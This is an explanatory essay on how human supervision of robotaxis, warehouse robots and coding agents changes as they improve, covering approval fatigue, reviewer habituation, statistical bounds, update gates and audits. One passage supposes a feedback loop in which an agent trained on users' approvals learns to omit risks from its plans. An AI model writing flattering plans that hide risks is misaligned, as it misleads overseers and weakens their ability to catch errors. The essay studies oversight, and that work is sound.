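Even so, removing the driver doesn't have to make a service more dangerous. Waymo reports that over 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This compares the whole service with ordinary driving, so it doesn't show how many mistakes remote staff prevented or how many a test driver would have caught.

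Companies still need test drivers. Waymo employs professional drivers to validate its technology, and 36 companies hold California permits for testing with a driver. In the year to November 2025, companies drove more than 9 million test miles in the state, about 4.2 million of them without a driver. At an average of 25 mph, test drivers would have spent about 192,000 hours supervising the other 4.8 million or so miles.

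## How does supervising software agents change as they improve?

A software agent is a program, built on a language model, that takes actions as well as answering questions. Given a task such as fixing a bug, it reads files, edits code, runs commands and checks the results. The person who set the task usually also supervises the agent. A programmer can stop checking an agent's every step by changing a setting, whereas companies tested robotaxis for years before they removed the driver.

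Most of these agents don't learn from individual corrections. If a programmer tells her agent to stop deleting log files, the model behind it stays the same. She can add the rule to a file of instructions that the agent reads at the start of each session, but this only works for mistakes she has noticed and can describe. Larger improvements come when the developer releases a new model, which changes everyone's agent at once. Cursor's coding model is an exception because it is updated frequently. Between releases, a programmer's habits may change more than her agent does.

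Someone supervising a software agent has more time to catch a mistake than someone watching a robot arm, because a bad edit can usually be undone. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimates that only 0.8% of the actions of agents built on its models are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, though that would still be 8,000 in every million.

People can supervise a software agent before, during or after its work. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set rules and limits before giving the agent a task, worked out a plan with it, monitored it as it ran and reviewed the result. A study that counts only interruptions will miss the time spent planning. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so other workplaces may differ.

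### What experienced users do differently

Anthropic's study contains the most detailed public data on how people supervise a coding agent over time. During the period it covers, users had to approve each of Claude Code's actions by default but could switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

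Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

Anthropic's explanation is that people change how they supervise. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt. Someone who lets the agent run has to stop it when it goes wrong. Suppose each turn includes 20 actions that need approval, and compare two users over 100 turns:

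| | Turns on auto-approval | Prompts answered | Interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 20 | 1,600 | 5 |
| Experienced user | 40 | 1,200 | 9 |

The experienced user's intervention rate is 80% higher, but they make about a quarter fewer decisions. The time they spend watching may have risen or fallen, because they may follow the agent's work closely, as Anthropic suggests, or look at the screen now and then while doing something else.

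Many interruptions have nothing to do with mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they stop the agent to correct or inform it in about three of every 100 turns. The data don't show how many mistakes they let through in the other 97 turns.

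The agent also stops to ask questions, and on complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or fail to stop at the right moments, which is also a weakness of the robots that call for help.

People seem to be less involved in the individual steps of harder work. Among agents built by Anthropic's customers, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds of them. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

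### Practice, selection or a better model

The figures on experience compare people at different stages, and those who reach the later stages are unusual, so the figures don't establish that people learn to trust the agent and to recognise when it needs help. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

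People who keep using the product may have preferred auto-approval from the start. Suppose 20 of 100 new users auto-approve everything and the other 80 approve each action by hand. If 50 of those 80 find this tedious and stop using the product, the share of users who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% (20 of the remaining 50), although nobody has changed their habits.

At the time, new users got prompts until they turned them off, so some of the rise may also reflect people finding the setting.

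Better models could also explain part of the trend, because a person's 750th session comes later than their tenth and is more likely to use a newer model. Anthropic has some evidence that better models aren't the only cause. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, whereas better models alone should produce a jump with each release. But people may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would also smooth out the jumps.

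In a separate analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. If people give a better agent harder tasks, they may interrupt it as often as before, even though it would need much less help with the old ones.

Figures from Anthropic's staff are stronger evidence that the agent itself improved. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If people had merely stopped checking, the success rate probably wouldn't have risen so much. However, the staff also had four more months of practice, and Claude judged which tasks were hard and which had succeeded.

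Fewer interventions per session also needn't mean less work. An employee who runs 10 sessions a week would go from 54 interventions to 33. If they ran 20 sessions a week because the agent had improved, they would intervene 66 times, more than at the start.

To separate these explanations, researchers could compare the same people on similar tasks just before and after a new release, when their experience has barely changed. They could also compare new and experienced users using the same model on the same day. Neither comparison would show how many errors people catch. Measuring that requires someone to check the work again or plant errors in it.

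### Approval fatigue

Approving each action protects users only if they read what they are approving. When approval requests come too often, people stop paying attention and click yes, a problem known as approval fatigue.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9% of prompts if one in 1,000 were dangerous. The company also found that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are willing to say no. They may give more thought to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones, although people can also reject a plan that has no mistakes because they prefer a different design.

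The experiment with planted commands is better evidence of fatigue, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous. The 1,053 paid testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Since they missed about 83% even early in a session, fatigue within a session can't be the main reason they missed so many.

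These numbers may not apply to ordinary work, because the testers worked in a test environment, where they had no code of their own to lose. Some of the drop may also occur because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so make up more of the later results. Anthropic published the experiment in support of a change to its own product, so an independent replication would be useful.

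Programmers may also click through prompts because reading them takes time. Suppose a programmer gets 200 prompts a day. If she spends five seconds on each, they take about 17 minutes. If she spends 30 seconds working out what each command would do, they take an hour and 40 minutes. An improved agent that runs longer tasks will generate more prompts, so careful approval can take more time even as each prompt becomes less likely to be dangerous.

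### Seven months of code review

Many teams have a person review an agent's finished work. The agent submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes to a project's code. The reviewer then approves it, comments on it or asks for changes.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Their 11,429 reviews came from public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub over about seven months in 2025. Unlike Anthropic's figures on experience, the study compares each person's earlier reviews with their later ones, so the result can't come from impatient people dropping out.

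Reviewers approved 30.1% of pull requests in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second. The change is larger between the first and last tenths:

| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

About half of the reviewers became more approving of the agents' pull requests, 28% became less so, and the rest didn't change. The pull requests did not get noticeably smaller. Reviewers did not become more lenient in general either. Between January and June, the approval rate for code written by people in the same projects fell from 37.8% to 29.1%.

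The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This is mostly waiting time, so it doesn't measure the work of reviewing. A reviewer who starts after 13 hours may spend two minutes or an hour reading the request.

Yu and colleagues favour the explanation that reviewers got used to approving and inspected less. They argue mainly that reviewers who began approving more also commented less, whereas reviewers who had only learned to trust the agent would still inspect the code as deeply. But reviewers usually comment when they find something to fix, so if the code got better, a reviewer who stayed just as careful would approve more of it and comment less.

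They also found that approvals followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. They take this as evidence that the people changed rather than the agents, but that is hard to establish because each reviewer gains experience as time passes. All four main agents received updates during the period, and the study did not measure how good their code was.

Approval rates can't settle the matter on their own. Suppose an agent submits 100 pull requests at a time and the reviewer approves everything that they don't find a defect in:

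| | Defective | Sent back | Approved | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 30 | 70 | 10 |
| Later, if the agent improved | 24 | 18 | 82 | 6 |
| Later, if the reviewer got careless | 40 | 18 | 82 | 22 |

The approval rate rises from 70% to 82% in both cases. In the first, the reviewer still catches three-quarters of the defects, and fewer escape than at the start. In the second, the reviewer catches fewer than half, and the number that escape more than doubles.

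*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for signs of lower effort in the wording of comments from the same dataset. Such signs are hard to detect with simple measures of wording, because half of the comments are no more than 11 words long and reviewers comment on different things. The change in behaviour is also small, as the average rise in reviewers' approval rates was only about a quarter of the standard deviation of the changes across reviewers.

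In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, developers found the agent's code hard to review, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct. This shortcut saves a lot of reading and may explain how people review so much code. But a test finds only the kinds of mistake that someone designed it to find, like the detector that caught dropped cups but missed crushed ones. The developers were aiming for efficient rather than perfect supervision, which is reasonable when a mistake is easy to undo.

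### Does supervising wear down the supervisor?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents erodes the abilities a supervisor needs. This is a stronger claim than that people check less.

The argument starts with how demanding supervision is. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is safe, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts. Because the agent now does the work, they also get less practice at it and lose track of the details, which makes them less able to recognise a mistake or take over. This applies Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants to office work.

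The evidence for the shortcuts is reasonably good. The planted commands show that people can miss most dangerous actions, and the interviews show experienced developers relying on quick checks. The evidence for lasting damage is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but those people weren't supervising an agent. They also cite research on automation in other fields and personal accounts from developers who find the work dulling.

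None of this shows that supervising coding agents for a year makes a person worse at finding bugs. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did worse after 50 prompts, but they might have recovered after a break. The GitHub reviewers changed over months, but nobody measured how many defects they could still find when they tried. A good test would assign some developers to work with agents and others without them, then give both groups the same buggy code to review when they are rested.

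Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever looks good, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries. Suppose users approve 70% of plans that mention a serious risk and 90% of plans that omit it. Training on these approvals would then favour omitting the risk, although no one intended this.

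The loop is a hypothesis, and it depends on how a company trains its models. Cursor's experience makes it more plausible, since its model picked up a bad habit from the way the company scored users' reactions, although tired users weren't the cause.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Anthropic's experienced users may be a partial counterexample, since they seem to have found a way of supervising that suits them, though it is unknown whether it catches enough mistakes.

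Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but point out that clearer explanations help only people who are still paying attention, and that explanations can be wrong or make people too trusting.

They also reject the idea that better-behaved agents will make supervision obsolete, because nobody has shown that such agents are achievable. But the work could get safer without perfect agents, even if supervision gets worse, as Mitchell and colleagues fear. As with the warehouse arm, a large enough fall in mistakes can outweigh worse supervision, provided that people don't give the agent more or riskier work.

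Some of their proposals would be useful whichever explanation is right. They suggest that an agent finish a sensible unit of work before presenting it for review, which would replace many small prompts with one larger decision. They also suggest having people write down their own view before they see the agent's, rotating reviewers, and planting known errors. Planted errors would help distinguish a better agent from a less careful reviewer, which approval rates can't do. Mitchell and colleagues warn that planting errors is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge employees' performance.

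### How much checking is left

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. They describe human attention as the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half the working week to read everything their agents produced.

Employees have responded by building tools to track their agents and by monitoring chains of automated work. The company calls this "meta-work", and most of it is assurance effort. Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions, according to *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

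That is a share of sessions, not of working hours. If an employee went from 100 sessions a month to 200 over the same period, meta-work would have grown more than fourfold, from 10 sessions to 44. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that software engineers' commits, the batches of changes they save to a project, increased fivefold in six months. So engineers may be spending more total work on managing agents but the same or less per commit, though commits vary in size.

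Agents also spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The fan-out formula shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent works for ten minutes, and a person then needs five minutes to check the result and assign the next task. One person can keep (10 + 5) ÷ 5 = 3 agents busy. With ten agents, the person gets to each one every 50 minutes, so each agent works for ten minutes and waits for the other 40, which is 80% of the time. The person is busy throughout, and the seven extra agents don't increase the total work done. The real figure may have other causes, such as people leaving a session open while they are in meetings.

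Faster or more reliable agents don't remove this limit unless each result also takes less time to check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without any help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Suppose a researcher hands over 100 such tasks and can't tell in advance which will fail. In March she would have to check 100 results and fix 77. In October she would still have to check all 100 but fix only 54, which is 30% fewer.

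She could check less if she knew where the agents were reliable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models. A sensible supervisor would check the code more closely. But a new model can change the pattern, as the update to Marvin did, and she would then have to learn the new one.

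Surveys suggest that checking AI's work, which some people now call "botsitting", takes up much of the time that AI saves. Vidmar (2026), in *Anthropic Turned Off the Human Reviewer. Its Own Numbers Explain Why*, cites figures of 11 hours a week saved and 6.4 hours spent checking, which leaves a gain of 4.6 hours. Both figures are self-reported. People can roughly recall how long they spent checking, but to estimate the hours they saved, they have to imagine doing the same work without AI, and they might not have done some of it at all.

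In the same figures, 69% of people who use AI say they have passed on work they hadn't fully verified, and 41% say they sometimes couldn't explain it if asked. People might be reluctant to admit this, so the true shares could be higher. But the figures don't distinguish a harmless typo in an internal memo from a security flaw in a bank's software, and they don't measure how much of the unverified work contained a mistake.

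## How much evidence is needed before supervision can be reduced?

Suppose the warehouse arm goes a day without a mistake, and its manager wants to stop paying someone to watch it. A day's 1,000 picks may be too few to justify that, because an arm that fails on average once in 1,000 picks still has a 37% chance of getting through the day without failing. A manager who needs failures to be rarer needs a longer clean record, for much the same reason that examples of rare mistakes take so long to collect.

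### The rule of three

If the arm fails on a share p of its picks, and one pick has no effect on the next, the probability of n picks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

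| Failure rate to rule out | Clean picks needed | Days of picking | Watching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than 1 | 1.7 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 | 17 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 30 | 167 hours |

The arm must be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing such a test. If the standard is one failure in 1,000 picks, an arm that fails once in 2,000 has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 picks without a failure, while an arm that fails once in 10,000 has a 74% chance.

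The rule is best known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) reminded surgeons that a series of operations without a death doesn't mean deaths won't happen. After 100 such operations, the true death rate could still be as high as 3%.

Small robot tests have the same problem even when they record failures. In *Episode-Calibrated Action Prefixes from Robot-Object Graph Forecasts* (2026), a simulated robot's forecasts went badly wrong in two of 60 attempts. That is 3.3%, but the 95% upper confidence limit is 10.12%, just above the study's target of 10%.

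### How far a car has to drive

Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars are at least that safe, a company would need about 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles, without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far. With a test driver in every car, people would spend 11 million hours watching, or about 5,500 working years.

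This is the minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, the company would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the death rate of human drivers. If its cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer. Kalra and Paddock conclude that the cars become harder to assess as they get better.

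Evidence about less serious harm takes much less time to collect. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough, and 100 cars could drive that distance in two months. But a car that rarely injures anyone might still have an unusual fault that kills people.

Fleets are much larger than they were in 2016. In February 2026, Waymo was driving four million miles a week, and at that rate 275 million miles takes about 16 months. However, Waymo drives those miles without anyone behind the wheel, so it gathers this evidence after deciding to remove the driver. Kalra and Paddock expected some uncertainty to remain when companies released their cars. They recommended pilot studies, along with regulations designed from the start to change as evidence came in.

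### What a clean record assumes

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that the conditions and the system stay the same, and that somebody notices every failure.

Three thousand picks of the same bottle from the same spot are not independent trials, because an arm that can lift the bottle once can probably do so again. They also provide little evidence about anything else. If only one pick in ten is a bottle, 3,000 clean picks include 300 bottles, enough to show a failure rate below 1% on bottles but not below 0.1%. A manager might therefore stop supervising boxes long before bottles. A record from a quiet January also may not apply in December, when the warehouse is full of gift wrapping.

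The bound assumes that somebody notices every failure, which is easy to forget because missed failures make a record look better. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing medical evidence, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before concluding anything from a report of no harm. If the supervisor catches a share d of failures, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). With a catch rate of 50%, 3,000 picks with no observed failures only rule out failure rates above 1 in 500.

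Software agents' logs can be much less complete than that. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to analyse 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in only 31% of the runs. If a company's logs were no better, 3,000 runs without a warning would only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 310.

### When the system keeps changing

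Updates break the assumption that the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, each new version starts with no record, so the most a company can show about a version depends on how long that version stays in use. An arm that gets a new policy every month makes 30,000 picks per version. If all of them are clean, they rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000, but the company has that evidence only when the policy is due to be replaced. An arm that gets a new policy every night makes 1,000 picks per version, so even a clean record can't rule out failure rates below 3 in 1,000.

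The old picks are still good evidence about how the company makes updates, because 30 clean days with 30 different versions show that the versions' average failure rate was below about 1 in 10,000. But one of those versions could have had a failure rate of 3 in 1,000 and still got through its day by luck, and tonight's version could be just as bad.

Engineers can also count part of the old version's record towards the new one. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all the available information when no failures have occurred. If engineers think that each of the old version's 3,000 clean picks is worth half a new one, they need only 1,500 clean picks from the new version to reach the usual standard. However, the choice of one half is a judgement, and it would be far too generous if the update made the arm drop soft packets that it used to handle well.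 The checks that worked on the old version may also have become less reliable.

### Which updates to let through

Engineers can use a gate instead of watching each new version for weeks. A gate is a test that compares a proposed update with the current version and determines whether the update is installed. It can admit a harmful update or block a useful one. When it blocks a useful one, people keep having to catch mistakes that the update would have removed.

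In *When Validation Stops Learning*, Ma and Wu (2026) measured both in a very simple simulation. A policy had to choose how hard to push an object so that it moved the right distance. It learned two tasks at the start and then eight more, one at a time. Ma and Wu ran this sequence 32 times, giving 256 chances to update the policy. To pass, an update had to raise success on the new task by at least five percentage points without lowering success on any old task by more than five. The gate could use 2,000 simulated attempts per update to check this.

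The researchers compared two gates with the same limit on the risk of admitting a bad update. One used a cautious calculation that assumes only that the difference between two versions on any attempt lies between −1 and 1, and it admitted none of the 256 updates. The other used how often the versions actually disagreed when they started from the same position, and it admitted 81 (31.6%).

The difference is largest when an update leaves old skills untouched. With three comparisons, the cautious gate needs 4,229 pairs of attempts for each, even if the two versions' results never differ, while the paired gate needs 117. The paired gate's calculation is essentially the rule of three, with a stricter confidence level because its allowed risk is divided among several tests. With 20,000 attempts per update, the paired gate admitted 229 updates and the cautious gate still admitted none.

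In those tests, every gate judged the same series of updates. Ma and Wu also let each gate's decisions affect what the policy learned next:

| Rule | Updates adopted | Final success over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 31.4% |
| Adopt everything, training on the new task only | 100% | 28.1% |
| Adopt everything, training on old and new tasks | 100% | 100% |
| Cautious gate | 0% | 31.4% |
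| Paired gate | 37.1% | 59.6% |

The paired gate admitted no update that broke the rules, but it missed 60.4% of the chances to make a worthwhile one. Adopting everything worked perfectly with one training method and was worse than never updating with the other. All of this evidence is synthetic, and the simulation was deliberately easy, with one proposed update in each round that couldn't affect old tasks. The results show that a gate can block most useful updates, but not how many a real robot's gate would block.

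*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) reports better results for gates, in experiments with language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory and tools. When a gate accepted every update that scored higher on a validation set, about 46% of the accepted updates weren't real improvements. With TRUST, the researchers' statistical gate, this fell to under 3%, and the agents still improved more on average. How much a gate helps therefore depends on the updates it screens. Ma and Wu's better training method produced hardly any bad updates, so a gate had few to reject.

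A gate that checks only average performance can also miss damage. In *TAME*, Hamm and Zhang (2026) had a language model repeatedly edit a prompt used for several kinds of task. Without a separate check on each kind, performance on one kind collapsed at some point in 13 of 30 runs while the average rose. The loss was no longer visible by the end of each run, but in a real service people would have been using the bad versions before then. When the gate compared performance on each kind of task with its starting level or its best level so far, no such collapse occurred in 30 runs. By the rule of three, that result is still compatible with a collapse rate of up to about 10%.

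How strict a gate should be depends on how much harm each mistake does. *SAGE* (2026) accounts for this in its test, which uses only the cases where the two versions' results differ. If breaking a working case does three times as much harm as fixing a failing one does good, more than three-quarters of the changed cases must be fixes.

The harm from a bad update also depends on how quickly someone can undo it. Suppose a useful update would remove five of the arm's ten daily mistakes. Blocking it for a month leaves people with 150 extra mistakes to catch. If a harmful update adds five mistakes a day and engineers remove it after three days, it causes 15. A strict gate on updates is then not worthwhile, unless one of those 15 mistakes could injure someone.

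### Checking a random sample

A company doesn't have to choose between checking everything and checking nothing. It can check a random sample, which reduces the work and still produces an estimate of the error rate. Suppose a software agent answers 10,000 customer requests a week and people audit 5% of its answers:

| Error rate | Errors per week | Errors found by the audit | Errors not found |
|---|---|---|---|
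| 1% | 100 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 every two weeks | 9 or 10 |

These figures assume that the reviewers miss nothing. If they catch only half of the errors, they find one a month at the lower error rate. At three minutes per answer, checking 500 answers takes 25 hours a week whatever the error rate, so even reviewers who miss nothing spend five hours per error found at the original rate and 50 hours at the lower one.

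An audit this size prevents very few errors, since 95% of answers go out unchecked. Its main use is to show the company when something has changed. If an update raises the error rate from 0.1% to 1%, the audit will almost certainly find at least one error within a week, and probably several. If the rate only doubles to 0.2%, the audit will find about one error a week instead of one every two weeks, and the company would need four or five months of audits to have a good chance of telling this apart from bad luck.

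If the company checks 500 answers a week, it takes six weeks to collect 3,000 without errors. Checking every answer shortens that to about two days. The company could check everything for two days after each update, then return to 5% if it finds no errors. This concentrates the checking when the old evidence is weakest, but it saves little work if updates arrive every few days.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

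People can prevent more errors for the same effort if they check the answers most likely to be wrong. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a study by the AI company Scale AI, measured how much checking this takes. They gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and any answer below a certain confidence would go to a human reviewer. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

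reliability = share not reviewed × accuracy of those answers + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy

The researchers chose each system's confidence threshold using half of the cases and tested it on the other half. To qualify, a system had to be reliable enough that the 95% lower bound, not just the estimate, reached 76%. Two systems with almost the same accuracy needed different amounts of review:

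| System | Accuracy alone | Share reviewed | Accuracy of unreviewed answers | Reliability with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 78% | 82.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 84% | 85.6% |

That is 392 reviews per 1,000 cases, compared with 296. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones, so fewer mistakes remained among the unreviewed answers.

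A third system, GLM-5.2, seemed to need review on only 10.9% of cases, with an estimated reliability of 76.2%. But the lower bound on that estimate was 72.5%, so the system didn't qualify. A company that looked only at the estimate would have reduced its supervision too soon.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90% of the time, but nobody reviewed the cases. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if that figure were as low as 67.7%, and GPT-5.4 if it were as low as 80.5%. The target is also modest, since it allows almost one answer in four to be wrong.

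The percentages also depend on how many confidence levels a system uses. A system with few levels may have to send people far more cases than the target requires. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five levels and had to send every case to a reviewer. If the developer changes the agent, the company has to run it on the cases again and requalify it.

### Getting the evidence sooner

Sequential testing lets engineers check results as they come in and stop as soon as they have enough. Doing this carelessly is dangerous. Suppose they restart the count after each failure and reduce supervision after 3,000 clean picks in a row. An arm that fails once in 1,000 picks has only a 5% chance of passing on any one try, but it will pass eventually, after about 19 days on average.

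A proper sequential test works like a series of bets against the claim that the arm is too unreliable. Engineers start with an imaginary stake of 1, which grows slightly with each clean pick and shrinks with each failure. The odds are set so that the stake can't be expected to grow if the claim is true. Engineers stop the test when the stake reaches 20, because the chance of it ever getting that high is at most 5% if the arm is too unreliable. Gao and colleagues use bets of this kind in TRUST.

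With one reasonable choice of odds, the arm needs about 3,330 clean picks to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. That is slightly more than the rule of three requires, but a failure during the test adds about 2,560 picks instead of invalidating it. Sequential testing therefore saves a lot of time when a system is clearly bad or an update is a large improvement, but a few hundred clean picks are still too few to show a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

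Planted mistakes give an estimate of d, the share of failures that reviewers catch. For the reviewer in the earlier example, who found 12 of 20, d is about 60%, so 3,000 apparently clean picks rule out failure rates above 1 in 600. But with only 20 planted mistakes, the true catch rate could be as low as 39%, which weakens the bound to about 1 in 390. The estimate could also be too high, even if the planted mistakes look exactly like real ones, because planting makes mistakes more common and people may be better at catching them when they are less rare. It also doesn't cover kinds of mistake that nobody has thought to plant.

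Simulation can produce thousands of trials in minutes, and Kalra and Paddock list it among the methods that could supplement road tests. But the rule of three then only bounds the failure rate in the simulator. Ma and Wu fitted a model of how far an object slides, using only gentle pushes, and then searched for the push that worked best in the model. In reality, firmer pushes moved the object less far than the model predicted. After 256 tries, the chosen push succeeded about 41 percentage points more often in the model than in reality. Fresh simulated trials didn't help, because they shared the same error. When the model's basic assumption was correct, the gap was less than half a percentage point. A failure in simulation is therefore a good reason to hold back an update, but a success is a weaker reason to reduce supervision.

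Targeted review finds more errors per hour than a random audit, but it measures the overall error rate poorly. Suppose the customer-service agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers, and the 1,000 answers it is least sure of contain 80 of them. People who review only those 1,000 see an error rate of 8%, when the overall rate is 1%, and they miss the 20 errors among the more confident answers. As with a robot that stops asking for help, if an update makes the agent more confident but no more accurate, reviewers have less work and miss more errors. To detect this, the company also has to audit a random sample of the confident answers. Checking 500 of those 9,000 each week would find about one of the 20 errors.
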